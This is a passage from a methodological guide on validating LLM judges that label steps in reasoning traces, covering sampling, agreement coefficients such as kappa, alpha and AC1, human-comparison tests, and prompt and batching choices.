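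Random sampling within each condition works well for common categories but finds too few examples of rare ones. If a category makes up 3% of steps, 100 random steps will contain about three examples on average, with a 5% chance of containing none. With three examples, measured recall can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. In Lee and colleagues' large dataset, assumptions make up 2.8% of steps and illustrative examples 1.1%. At those rates, even their 2,100 hand-labeled steps would include only about 59 assumptions and 23 illustrative examples.

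Researchers can collect more of the rare steps by running the judge first and sampling heavily from those it flags. They also need to sample steps it did not flag, to estimate how many it missed. Suppose a judge flags 300 of 10,000 steps as checks. People label 100 of the flagged steps and find that 80 are checks, which suggests about 240 among all 300. They also label 300 of the other 9,700 steps and find 3 checks, or 1%, which suggests that the judge missed about 97. Its estimated recall is 240 out of 337, or 71%.

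Pooling the labeled steps without weighting them would give a recall of 96%, since the judge caught 80 of the 83 checks in the sample. That figure is too high because each unflagged step in the sample represents about 32 steps in the full dataset, while each flagged step represents only 3. The corrected figure is also uncertain because it depends heavily on the 3 missed checks. The uncertainty in that count alone allows a recall from about 46% to 88%. Labeling more unflagged steps would help, especially ones that a keyword list or a second judge marks as possible checks, provided that the researchers weight these steps correctly too.

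Jeong and colleagues sampled up to 12 spans per operation. This ensures that rare operations are represented, but it also gives them far more weight in the 76% match than they have in the traces. Twelve spans are also too few to estimate agreement precisely for a single operation. If people agreed with 10 of the 12 labels, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 95%.

Ramineni and colleagues sampled by outcome instead. They weighted the sample so that about 80% of the hand-labeled traces would end in a wrong answer, although the Qwen3 models answered only 9.6% of questions wrongly. This makes sense in a study of biased answers, but a judge's accuracy on the sample is then not a good estimate of its accuracy on the full dataset. A judge that is right on 75% of traces with wrong answers and 95% of the others would score 79% on the sample and 93% on the full dataset.

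### How many steps, and from how many traces

GPT-5 matched the human majority on 64 of 84 spans, or 76%, with a 95% Wilson confidence interval of about 66% to 84%. The judge could therefore plausibly be wrong on anywhere from a sixth to a third of spans. Narrowing the margin to 5 percentage points either way would require about 280 spans, and narrowing it to 3 points would require about 780.

These calculations assume that each step is independent evidence, but steps from one trace often share a subject, a style and a source of confusion. If a model writes "Hmm" before each of 40 calculations in one long solution, a judge that mistakes "Hmm" for doubt would mislabel all 40, and those errors would reveal only one weakness.

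Survey statisticians estimate the loss of information with the formula 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of steps per trace and r measures how similar errors are within a trace, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 100 steps from each of 10 traces and an r of only 0.05, the result is 5.95, so the 1,000 steps contain about as much information as 168 independent ones. If the judge is right on 80% of the steps, the margin of error is about 6 points rather than 2.5.

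In practice, researchers don't need to know r. They can use a cluster bootstrap, which draws whole traces at random with replacement until it has as many as the original set. It then calculates the judge's accuracy on that sample and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of these accuracies is the interval. Fang and colleagues use this method for their main results, though not for testing the judge. They resample whole questions 10,000 times because each question produces several related responses. If a reference set contains several traces for the same problem, researchers should likewise resample whole problems.

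The method is unreliable with only a handful of traces, so it is usually better to label a few steps from each of many traces than every step from a few. But coders still need to read enough of each trace to understand the steps, so labeling three steps in each of a hundred long traces takes a lot of time.

### Keeping the final test separate

Researchers usually try several models and prompts before choosing a judge. If they report the chosen judge's score on the same steps they used to choose it, the score will tend to be too high, because it was probably raised by chance. Suppose ten prompts are all 80% accurate and make unrelated mistakes. On 100 steps, the highest score among them will be about 86% on average. The bias is always upward, but it is usually smaller in practice because prompts for the same model tend to make similar mistakes.

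Lee and colleagues used the same hand-labeled traces to choose the best of five judges and to report the winners' scores. The two best judges for function labels scored 0.865 and 0.859, so picking the higher scorer probably inflated the reported score only slightly. A bigger concern is that the coders used their disagreements on these traces to write the judge's guidelines and examples, which may help the judge more on these traces than on new ones.

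Ramineni and colleagues planned for this and set aside 21 traces for choosing the judge and 86 for the final test, which add up to 107, although they describe 100 labeled traces. But the kappas they report cover the full set, including the traces used to choose the judge. Twenty-one traces are also too few to separate good judges from mediocre ones. A judge that gets 17 of 21 right on a label could have a true accuracy anywhere from 60% to 92%.

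They also dropped "missing logic" and "unresolved" because the judge's kappa on these labels was below 0.3 (0.18 and 0.07, respectively). Dropping labels that a judge can't apply is sensible, and few studies do it. But they kept "outside topical knowledge", which had a kappa of exactly 0.30. With about 100 traces, a rough interval around that figure runs from 0.12 to 0.48, so it isn't clearly better than the 0.18 for "missing logic". A study that sets such a threshold should apply it to the selection data and then report the remaining labels' scores on the test data.

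The split should keep all traces for the same problem on the same side. Otherwise the judge's prompt may contain an example from one solution to a problem while the test set contains a nearly identical sentence from another.

### Testing a judge without human labels

Researchers can check a judge without human labels by running it twice, comparing it with other models, or rewording the definitions to see whether its labels change. Fang and colleagues did all three. Labels from the same model matched on 82% to 91% of steps across two runs, and labels from different models matched on 75% to 80%. These checks can expose an unreliable judge, but they can't show that a stable label is correct.

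The high agreement in Fang and colleagues' rewording check may be misleading, because the printed rewrites don't mean the same thing as the original definitions. The original definition of "practical values" covers steps that prescribe at least two concrete actions, while the rewritten one covers verdicts about what is right or wrong in principle. The models gave the same label under the original and rewritten definitions on 80% to 89% of steps, which Fang and colleagues take as evidence of stability. If the models really received the printed definitions, this agreement suggests that they were largely relying on the category names.

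Agreement between models also helped shape the original definitions. Over 78 rounds, a model rewrote definitions that other models had applied differently, often adding concrete cues such as "first" and "then" for practical values. Such cues make a category easier to apply consistently, but they may also move it away from what the researchers wanted to measure.

*Validating Large Language Model Annotations* (Hansen, 2026), a US Federal Reserve working paper, proposes a more elaborate test that compares labels with the text itself instead of with human labels. One reason to avoid human labels is that they can be unreliable too, since people get tired and interpret instructions differently. Hansen also cites an estimate that 33% to 46% of crowd workers use language models for their tasks, and the labels from those workers aren't independent of models.

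In this test, a model labels a passage, for instance as negative in tone, then writes many new passages from that label and a general description of the topic, style and length. A second model converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the researcher uses these to measure the new passages' average similarity to the original. To decide how much similarity is enough, the researcher repeats the comparison with generated passages in place of the original. The label fails if the original's score falls in the bottom 5% of those results.

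Hansen adds two conditions because the test only works if the model can write passages that fit a given label. The model must assign the intended label when it reads its own new passages, at least 90% of the time in the experiments. Passages written for different labels must also differ enough in meaning. On five financial texts, the labels positive, neutral and negative passed every time. When "mostly positive" and "mostly negative" were added, two texts received the label "mostly negative", but the model recognized that label in only 7% and 5% of the passages it had written to fit it. Such a failure is a useful warning about the category, and finding it takes no human labor.

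In a larger trial on sentences from financial news, 82% of labels passed the test where human readers had all agreed on the tone, and 68% passed where they had disagreed. The same labels matched the human ones 92% of the time in the first group and 65% in the second. The labels that failed the test were not always the ones that differed from the human labels. About half of the model's positive labels on sentences that people had labeled neutral passed the test. Hansen argues that in some of these cases the model's label reflected something the readers missed, but acknowledges that there is no ground truth to settle the question.

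The test would probably be harder to use on reasoning steps. "15 × 17 = 255" can be a first calculation or a check of an earlier one, so passages written for the two labels could be nearly identical, and the test requires them to differ. Including the earlier steps in the prompt might help, but the similarity score would still depend heavily on the mathematical content, which indicates little about a step's function.

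Hansen also acknowledges that the test can't detect errors that cancel out, as when a model swaps positive and negative both when labeling text and when writing it. Such a complete swap is unlikely, but with reasoning steps, a model seems much more likely to misapply a category in the same way in both tasks. Suppose a model treats any sentence opening with "Wait" as a check. When asked to write checks, it writes sentences that open with "Wait", labels them as checks, and judges them similar to the original sentence. Its labels could pass all three parts of the test while contradicting the codebook. Two people labeling even 50 of those sentences blind would probably expose the problem.

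## Measuring agreement between judge and humans

Once people have labeled the reference set, researchers can compare the judge's labels with theirs. Suppose people labeled 50 of 1,000 steps as backtracking. The judge also labeled 50 steps as backtracking, but only 30 of them are the same steps. It missed 20 and wrongly flagged 20 others. Researchers call a table of these counts a confusion matrix:

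| | Judge: backtracking | Judge: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: backtracking | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| People: other | 20 | 930 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The judge matches the human labels on 960 of the 1,000 steps, a raw agreement of 96%. But its recall and precision are both 60%, so 40% of the steps it flagged are not backtracking. Almost all of the agreement comes from the 930 steps that neither the judge nor the humans flagged, and a judge that never flagged anything would still score 95%.

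### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement that two labelers would reach if they assigned the same labels in the same proportions, but at random. With Po for observed agreement and Pe for agreement expected by chance, the formula is:

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

In the example, the judge and the humans each label 5% of the steps as backtracking. Random labels in those proportions would agree on "backtracking" for 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of steps and on "other" for 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%, so Pe is 0.905. Kappa is therefore (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or 0.58. The judge that never flags anything gets a kappa of 0.

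Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two labelers who label the same steps. Fleiss' kappa also works with three or more labels per step, and different people can label different steps as long as every step gets the same number of labels. Po is then the share of label pairs on the same step that match, and Pe comes from the pooled labels instead of each labeler's own proportions. Because both labelers flagged 50 steps in the example, pooling leaves the result at 0.58.

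Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − Do / De, where Do is the observed disagreement, here 0.04, and De is the disagreement expected by chance. De is the probability that two labels differ when drawn at random from a pool of all 2,000 labels from both sides. The pool contains 100 backtracking labels and 1,900 others, so De is 2 × 100 × 1,900 / (2,000 × 1,999), or 0.095. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.04 / 0.095 = 0.58.

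With complete data and many steps, alpha is nearly identical to Fleiss' kappa, but alpha also works when some labels are missing and can give more weight to worse disagreements. It would suit the scores from 0 to 2 that Li, Kargupta and colleagues gave to whole traces, where a 0 against a 2 is a more serious disagreement than a 1 against a 2.

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 because kappa can be low even when labelers almost always agree. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* explains that Gwet attributed this to the way kappa calculates chance agreement (Pe). AC1 keeps the kappa formula but calculates Pe differently. It multiplies each category's pooled share by 1 minus that share, adds up the results, and divides the sum by the number of categories minus 1. In the example, Pe is 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, and AC1 is (0.96 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) = 0.96.

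That 0.095 is also the probability that two random labels disagree. *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa* (Vach and Gerke, 2023) objects to comparing agreement with this probability, because doing so makes AC1 rise as a category becomes rarer and can put it well above 0 even if the two sets of labels are unrelated. If the judge flagged 50 steps at random, it would find only two or three of the real ones, but AC1 would still be about 0.90. If it never flagged anything, AC1 would be 0.95.

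| Measure | When it applies | Judge in the example | Judge that never flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Any labels, with no correction for chance | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Cohen's kappa | Two labelers, same steps | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| Fleiss' kappa | Two or more labels per step, same number for each | 0.58 | −0.03 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of labelers, missing labels, ordered categories | 0.58 | −0.03 |
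| Gwet's AC1 | Two or more labelers, unordered categories | 0.96 | 0.95 |

Kappa is also fairly easy to interpret for a rare category. When two labelers use the category equally often, kappa equals (s − p) / (1 − p), where p is the category's share of the steps and s is the chance that one labeler chose it given that the other did. When p is small, kappa is only slightly below s. In the example, s is 0.60 and kappa is (0.60 − 0.05) / 0.95, again 0.58.

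This works only if researchers calculate kappa for backtracking separately. Suppose they split the other 950 steps into 450 computing steps and 500 planning steps. The judge never confuses computing with planning, and its 40 mistakes involving backtracking are split evenly between the two. Raw agreement is still 96%, but chance agreement drops to 0.455 because there are now two common categories instead of one. Kappa for the whole codebook is 0.93, but 40% of the steps flagged as backtracking are still wrong, which readers could not tell from the 0.93 alone.

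*Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* extends Fleiss' kappa to schemes that allow several labels per item and likewise recommends checking each category's kappa.

### When nearly every label is the same

Kappa depends on both how well the judge recognizes a category and how common that category is. Suppose the judge still finds 60% of backtracking steps and wrongly flags 2.1% of the others, but the traces contain only 10 backtracking steps in 1,000. It then finds 6 of the 10 and wrongly flags about 21 other steps. Raw agreement rises to 97.5%, while kappa falls from 0.58 to 0.32.

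The lower kappa is informative for a researcher who wants examples of backtracking, who is worse off because precision has also fallen, from 60% to 22%. The drop in kappa still understandably bothers people, since the judge's error rates haven't changed.

This dispute matters for *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026), a study in which GPT-5.4 wrote assessments of freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. A proper assessment determines in four steps whether the state interfered with the applicant's expression and whether the interference was lawful, had a legitimate aim, and was necessary in a democratic society. Three senior law students marked each step as present or absent in 60 assessments, making 240 decisions each. They disagreed on only 11 of the 240. Agreement between pairs of students was 97%, but Fleiss'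 kappa was 0.14.

Raina and colleagues argue that the students agreed strongly and that the low kappa is an artifact of the formula. Nearly every step was present, so chance alone would produce about 96% agreement, leaving very little room for the students to do better. AC1 for the same labels would be 0.97.

The other view is that the sample can't show whether the students can tell a missing step from a present one. The published figures imply that only 13 of the 720 labels were "absent", with nine steps getting one such label, two getting two, and none getting three. When one student marked a step absent, another agreed only about 15% of the time. That is more than the 2% expected by chance, which is why kappa is above 0, but it is poor evidence that the students shared an understanding of what counts as missing.

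The labels are good enough to support the finding that GPT-5.4 nearly always includes the four steps, because the 11 splits could hardly change it. They are of little use for finding the assessments that omit a step. "Artifact" seems too generous a word. It suggests that the students could recognize missing steps and that the formula hid this, but the study had almost no missing steps to test them on. Adding assessments with some steps deliberately removed would show much more clearly whether the students can recognize them.

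The three judges in the study matched the students' consensus on 96% to 98% of these decisions, but a judge that marked every step as present would have matched it on 238 of 240, or 99%.

The students also rated from 1 to 5 how comprehensive each step was. Alpha was 0.09 among the students and 0.41 among the judges, and each judge's ratings had a correlation of only 0.16 to 0.33 with the students' average. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are reliable but not valid. The judges may well share a mistaken standard for good legal reasoning, but the students' average is also noisy. If we treat the alpha of 0.09 as the correlation between two students' ratings, even a perfect judge would have a correlation of only about 0.48 with the average of three students. Raina and colleagues attribute the students' low alpha to the narrow range of ratings, which would also lower the judges' correlations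 with the students' average.

### Where the cut-offs come from

Many papers describe a kappa of 0.61 or more as "substantial" agreement. The term comes from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977), which labels values from 0 to 0.20 slight, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. Landis and Koch wanted consistent wording for discussing one example, and described the divisions as "clearly arbitrary".

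In that example, two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, sorted patients into four classes from certain to doubtful multiple sclerosis. They agreed on 43% of the 149 Winnipeg patients. Cohen's kappa is 0.21, which counts as fair, but Fleiss' formula gives 0.18, which counts as slight. The Winnipeg neurologist considered 84 of these patients certain cases and the New Orleans neurologist only 44, a difference that neither "fair" nor "slight" conveys. The original investigators wanted to compare the disease across places, so such a difference could have invalidated their conclusions.

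The labels are even less suitable for AC1. In the 1,000-step example, the same judge's agreement with people would be "moderate" by kappa (0.58) and "almost perfect" by AC1 (0.96). Vach and Gerke therefore warn against applying the scale to AC1, as does *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*.

Krippendorff's stricter limits also began as a working rule. In a 1969 study of violence on television, Krippendorff and three colleagues reported variables with reliability above 0.8 and drew only tentative conclusions from those between 0.67 and 0.8. He later recommended these limits to other content analysts, usually as 0.800 and 0.667. They are a sensible warning about unreliable data, but nobody derived them from how much error would change a particular finding.

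A judge can pass every one of these cut-offs and still produce a false finding. Suppose two models each backtrack in 100 of 1,000 steps. The judge labels the first model's steps perfectly, but finds only 80 of the second model's backtracking steps, with no false alarms. Kappa is 1 for the first model and 0.88 for the second, both "almost perfect". The study would nevertheless report that the first model backtracks 25% more often than the second. On the other hand, the judge with a kappa of 0.58 in the earlier example gets the share of backtracking exactly right, because its misses and false alarms cancel. (A later section covers how to correct such rates.)

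### Comparing the judge with another person

A fixed cut-off also doesn't account for how hard the task is. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeats yes-or-no labeling tasks from 14 political science studies, with people and language models using the same codebooks. Models agreed more with people on the tasks where people agreed more with each other. Low agreement between a judge and humans can therefore be a sign of ambiguous text or an unclear rule.

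In *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to divide a judge's errors into those caused by an ambiguous task and those caused by the model. They had two graduate students label a sample using the same instructions as the model, and used the students' error rate to estimate how many of the model's errors came from the task. When they replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-5, the errors attributed to the model fell, while those attributed to the task changed by less than one percentage point.

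Their formula makes much of this result likely in advance. If people are wrong on 20% of items and the model on 40%, the formula attributes errors on 13.3% of items to the task. If a better model is wrong on 30%, that figure falls by only 1.3 points, to 12%. The formula also doesn't measure whether people and the model made mistakes on the same items. Counting how many of the judge's errors fall on steps where people disagreed with each other would be more direct, and the labels of Jeong and colleagues allow this.

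Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a formal test of whether a judge agrees with people about as well as another person does. It requires at least three people who label the same items, and 50 to 100 items are usually enough. The procedure has four steps:

1. Set one person aside. For each item, find the share of the remaining people whose label matches the judge's, and the share whose label matches that of the person set aside.
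2. Count the items on which the judge does at least as well as this person, and those on which the person does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
3. Subtract the judge's rate from the person's rate, and use a t-test to check whether the person's advantage is smaller than a margin called ε (epsilon).
4. Repeat this for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

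The margin lets a researcher accept a judge that is slightly worse than a human annotator because the judge is cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 when they are skilled but not expert, and 0.1 when they are crowd workers.

Suppose three trained students label 100 steps. The researcher sets one student aside and compares that student's labels and the judge's with those of the other two. The judge matches the other two better on 12 steps, the student matches them better on 15, and the judge and student tie on 73. The judge therefore does at least as well as the student on 85% of steps, and the student does at least as well as the judge on 88%, which gives the student an advantage of 0.03. With a margin of 0.15, the t-test gives a p-value of about 0.012, and the judge passes if the results for the other two students are similar. With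 a margin of 0.1, the p-value is about 0.09 and the judge fails.

The margin can determine the result, so researchers should choose it before they see the data. In experiments by Calderon and colleagues, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when the margin was above 0.3, and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05.

The test has a serious problem with rare categories, which Calderon and colleagues acknowledge. In one dataset, people gave 89% of summaries the top score for consistency, and a judge that always gave the top score would have passed. The same thing would happen with backtracking. If 5% of steps are backtracking and a judge labels every step "other", a person can beat it only on steps that the person labeled as backtracking. The person's advantage can't be much more than 0.05, which is below even the smallest recommended margin, so the judge would pass.

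Their remedy is to weight each item by the inverse of its category's frequency, so that every category has the same total weight. In the 1,000-step example, each backtracking step would count as much as 19 non-backtracking steps. But this makes the result depend heavily on the 50 backtracking steps. By the formula Calderon and colleagues use, the 1,000 weighted steps would carry only about as much information as 190 equally weighted ones, and 100 steps in the same proportions would carry only about as much as 19.

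A related approach measures how agreement within a group of people changes when the judge replaces one of them. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) tests whether agreement stays the same within a set margin. This test can fail a judge for raising agreement, which is odd if the aim is to find good labels. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) checks only that agreement doesn't fall too far. It repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human labels for each, and replaces one with the judge's label. By default, it allows disagreement, measured as 1 minus alpha, to grow by at most 10%. It doesn't require the same people to label every item, which helps when a few people each label different traces.

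This test should also catch the judge that never flags backtracking. Suppose each pair of people agrees as well as the two sides in the 1,000-step example, with an alpha of 0.58. Replacing one of the three labels on every step with "other" would lower alpha by about 0.30, to 0.28, when the permitted loss is only 0.04.

Omar and colleagues checked their test on a set of photographs with known correct labels. The test passed 8 of the 9 combinations of judge and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 that were less accurate. Across 20 varied datasets, judges passed in 35% of cases with the default prompt and 47% when the researchers counted each judge's best prompt. The 47% is slightly inflated because the researchers chose the best prompt after seeing the results.

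If people barely agree with each other, doing as well as another person is weak evidence that a judge is reliable. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a judge that labeled at random began to pass their test when agreement between people fell below 0.1, so they recommend the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. Calderon and colleagues advise a smaller margin when agreement is low, particularly with many categories, because ties become more common and make their test easier to pass.

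*From Directions to Regions* (2026), an interpretability paper, shows that agreement between a judge and humans can be hard to interpret. Three people and a language model labeled 58 directions in another model's activations. Average kappa was 0.29 between people and 0.44 between the judge and people. The paper calls 0.29 moderate, but it is only fair on Landis and Koch's scale. The judge won against all three people in the alternative annotator test.

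The judge may have been more accurate than the people. If labelers make unrelated mistakes, the kappa between two of them is roughly the product of their kappas with the truth. Each person would then have a kappa of about 0.54 with the truth, and the judge about 0.8. But the results could look the same if the people and the judge all relied on the same misleading cue and the judge applied it more consistently. No test that treats human labels as the standard can rule this out.

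### What to report

A study that relies on a judge's labels should report the following:

- **The confusion matrix for the whole codebook, as counts.** Readers can see which categories the judge confuses and in which direction, and can calculate whichever coefficient they prefer. The irrCAC package, available through the R Project, computes most of them from such a table.
- **Recall and precision for each category, with the number of steps behind each figure.** One overall kappa is not a substitute. If a study also reports kappa, alpha or AC1, it should name the coefficient and give the raw agreement next to it.
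- **Intervals.** In the 1,000-step example, the 95% interval for recall runs from about 46% to 72%, and for kappa from about 0.46 to 0.70, even if every step is independent evidence. Resampling whole traces accounts for similar errors within a trace. It also avoids a problem identified by Gwet, in *Large Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa*, which shows that the variance formula researchers commonly use for Fleiss' kappa is not valid for confidence intervals.
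- **Agreement between people on the same steps, before any discussion, for each category.** Readers need it to tell whether a recall of 60% is poor or close to what a person would achieve.
- **The details of any test against another person.** These include who the people were, how the researchers trained them, which margin they chose and why, and whether they weighted rare categories.

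## Choosing and prompting the judge

A recall or kappa figure applies to one combination of model, prompt and way of feeding in the steps. Changing any of these can change the labels, so researchers need to fix all three before the final test and keep them for the full dataset. Much of the evidence on these choices comes from judges that labeled tweets, student answers or classroom talk. This evidence shows what can go wrong, but the effects may be larger or smaller on reasoning traces.

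### How much of the trace to show

In *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave their judges one step at a time, with no other context. Zhang, Shang and colleagues showed GPT-5.6 the problem and all the reasoning so far. In *Capable yet Parsimonious*, Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026) included neighboring steps, but only to help the judge identify what the target step refers to and what role it plays.

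A judge that sees only the step can't tell a repeated calculation from a first one, so it has to rely on the wording. In the guidebook by Li, Zhang and colleagues, a sentence's label depends on both the sentence and its context, so such a judge couldn't follow it.

A judge that sees the whole trace may label a step based on what happens later. For example, "Let's try x = 3" is a tentative attempt when the model writes it, but if x = 3 works out ten sentences later, the judge may label the step as part of the main solution. If researchers will use the labels to train a probe on activations from that step, the judge should probably not see anything after it.

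### One step at a time or in batches

Labeling one step per call is expensive because every call repeats the codebook. In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) had eight models label 3,962 tweets in batches of 1 to 1,000. For six of the models, going from single tweets to batches of 100 cut token costs by more than 80% and lowered accuracy by less than 2 percentage points.

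However, accuracy can stay stable while many individual labels change. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) had five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters judge 2,000 items per task, both alone and in random batches of 25. When they reshuffled the items into new batches, 11% to 22% of the yes-or-no decisions about harmful comments and short student answers changed. They also tried renaming the items and rewording the instruction, and the change with the larger effect altered only 4.2% to 8.4% of decisions. Yet a standard measure of how well the judgments separated the two human-labeled groups stayed within about 0.03 of its value when the models judged items alone. In models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, reshuffling the batches still changed 6% to 15% of decisions.

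Both results can be true because a judge can make the same number of mistakes on different items. Suppose a judge gives yes-or-no labels to 1,000 steps twice and makes 200 mistakes each time, but only 120 of them are the same. Accuracy is 80% in both runs, yet 160 labels differ. The difference may not show up in a study that reports only the share of checking steps, but a steering vector would come from a noticeably different set of sentences. The share can also change. One model flagged 49% of comments as harmful when it judged them one at a time and 31% when it judged them in batches.

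The effect was much smaller on an easy task, rating reviews by stars, where new batches changed 2.9% to 3.9% of decisions. Labeling reasoning steps is probably closer to the harder tasks, at least near unclear boundaries such as that between checking and computing.

Reasoning steps, unlike comments, depend on their neighbors for context, so researchers wouldn't shuffle them. But the batch boundaries are still arbitrary. Researchers can shift every boundary by half a batch and count how many labels change. If many do, they can label one step per call and keep the codebook and earlier text in a cached prefix, which a provider can reuse without reprocessing it. Xie and Alanwar recommend this for ambiguous items. *ReProbe* (2025), which trains probes on labeled steps, also gives the judge one step per call for long traces, along with the question and the earlier steps.

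### Earlier labels and written reasons

A judge that labels a batch can read the labels it has already written. Xie and Alanwar swapped in labels from another batch without changing the texts, and 7% to 23% of decisions changed. Li, Fan and colleagues deliberately show their judge the categories it gave to earlier sentences. This may help it recognize a check that spans many sentences, but one wrong "checking" label could also lead to several more. The resulting long runs of one category would distort any count of how often one kind of step follows another.

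Carry-over can be stronger when the earlier label belongs to the same item, as when a second judge reviews a first judge's work. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had GPT-4.1 sort marketing messages into three compliance categories. It labeled 167 of 219 messages correctly on its own, but switched 17 of those to a wrong label when the prompt presented that label as an earlier result. An older classifier had mislabeled another 222 messages. GPT-4.1 labeled 48 of these correctly on its own, but only 25 when it saw the old label.

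A warning to disregard earlier results reduced the switches to 7 of 163. It didn't help in a separate test with numerical scores, so leaving out the earlier label is safer. The warning also raised the number of corrected messages from 48 to 66 when there was no earlier label to disregard, which shows that a seemingly irrelevant sentence in a prompt can change labels.

It is less clear whether the judge should give a reason before its label. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that judges that reason first are less influenced by the length and order of the answers they compare. But in *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), anchoring, the influence of a number or label seen beforehand, was as strong with the most reasoning as with none. In the marketing test, GPT-4.1 corrected 34 more of the old classifier's errors when asked to analyze each message before labeling it,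 but it mislabeled 18 messages that it had labeled correctly without the analysis. Overall accuracy rose only from 49% to 52%.

Written reasons can still help find errors. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues collected 30,300 labels of teachers' remarks from four models, along with the models' reasons. A simple classifier given only the reasons was right 81% of the time when predicting whether a label was correct. Reasons for wrong labels were usually longer and contained more words such as "might" and "could".

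This method works less well for categories that require interpretation, and checking is probably one of them. It also can't find missed examples in that study, because the models wrote reasons only when they found a teaching move. A researcher could have people first review the labels with long or hesitant reasons, along with a random sample of the others.

### Category order, temperature and repeated runs

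The order of the options can affect a judge's answer. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) identifies the order of a rubric's levels and the names of its scores as sources of bias. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), swapping the order of two business descriptions somewhat shifted the answers of all three models. Asking about several criteria together rather than separately also changed many results. A judge that picks one category from a list of eight may therefore label a step differently from one that answers eight yes-or-no questions.

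Asking many questions at once can also lower accuracy. Pipal and colleagues found little loss with up to 10 questions per tweet for seven of their eight models. With 25 questions, those seven lost 1.6 to 6.1 points, and the eighth lost 15.5. A long prompt with only four questions did not cause this loss, so the number of questions seems to be the problem rather than the prompt's length. Codebooks with dozens of yes-or-no categories may need to be split across several calls.

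Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely token, which makes labels more repeatable but not necessarily more accurate. Kapetanovic and colleagues found about the same anchoring at four temperatures from 0 to 2. Small rounding differences can still change a close decision when the model always picks the most likely token. Xie and Alanwar's models chose tokens this way, but running the prompts one at a time instead of together changed 0.5% to 2.1% of decisions. Some models, including the two GPT-5 models that Pipal and colleagues used, have no temperature 0 option.

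Fang and colleagues found that labels of reasoning steps also vary between runs. Researchers can reduce this variation by running the judge several times and taking the majority label. If a judge labels a step correctly 70% of the time, a majority of five independent runs will be correct about 84% of the time. But if it mislabels a step 95% of the time, the majority will almost always be wrong.

Much of the effect of batching also remains after voting. Xie and Alanwar took the majority label across nine orderings of the items in each batch, but 52% to 60% of the label changes between one set of batches and another remained. Even the majority label from fifteen different random batches differed from the label given to the item on its own in 8.4% to 17.8% of decisions.

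Running a few reasonable prompts and models is usually more informative than repeating one setup many times. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows that ordinary confidence intervals leave out the uncertainty from these choices, and that the problem gets worse as the dataset grows. If a judge labels 10% of 250,000 steps as checking, the usual margin of error is about 0.1 percentage points. If another reasonable prompt gives 12%, that margin badly understates the uncertainty.

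### Keeping the model version fixed

Companies can update a model without changing the name researchers use to call it. Imran and Zaman (2026), in *OLAF*, recommend keeping 50 to 100 items that at least two experts have labeled with good agreement. Whenever the model version, prompt or settings change, researchers rerun the judge on these items and check whether its agreement with the experts or its mix of labels has shifted.

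A set of 100 labeled steps can miss modest changes in the judge. If an update changes 4% of labels, only about four will differ, which could easily be ordinary variation between runs. Researchers can also rerun the updated judge on a thousand steps that it labeled earlier, which requires no new human work, and compare the number of changed labels with the number that changed between two runs of the same version.

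Using the same version of the judge throughout a study is easier with downloadable weights, because a researcher can save them. A company may update its hosted model, so it helps to label all the conditions during the same period and in mixed order. If the judge labels unsteered traces in March and steered ones in June, an update in May could look like an effect of steering.

### When judges agree with a keyword list

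Zhang, Zhang and colleagues used three judges (GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5) and a keyword list to sort steps into "reflection", "backtracking" and "others", then compared the results. The list treated "Wait", "hold on" and "Let me check" as reflection, and phrases such as "Alternatively" and "another approach" as backtracking. Every pair of methods agreed on more than 85% of steps, and GPT-5 and GPT-4o agreed on about 94%. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that their labels are reliable and consistent.

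The labels are consistent, but this is weak evidence that they are correct. The comparison includes no human labels, and raw agreement can be high by chance if most steps are "others". For example, if both methods put 80% of steps in "others", 15% in reflection and 5% in backtracking, they would agree on 66.5% of steps by chance. Agreement of 85% would then give a kappa of only 0.55.

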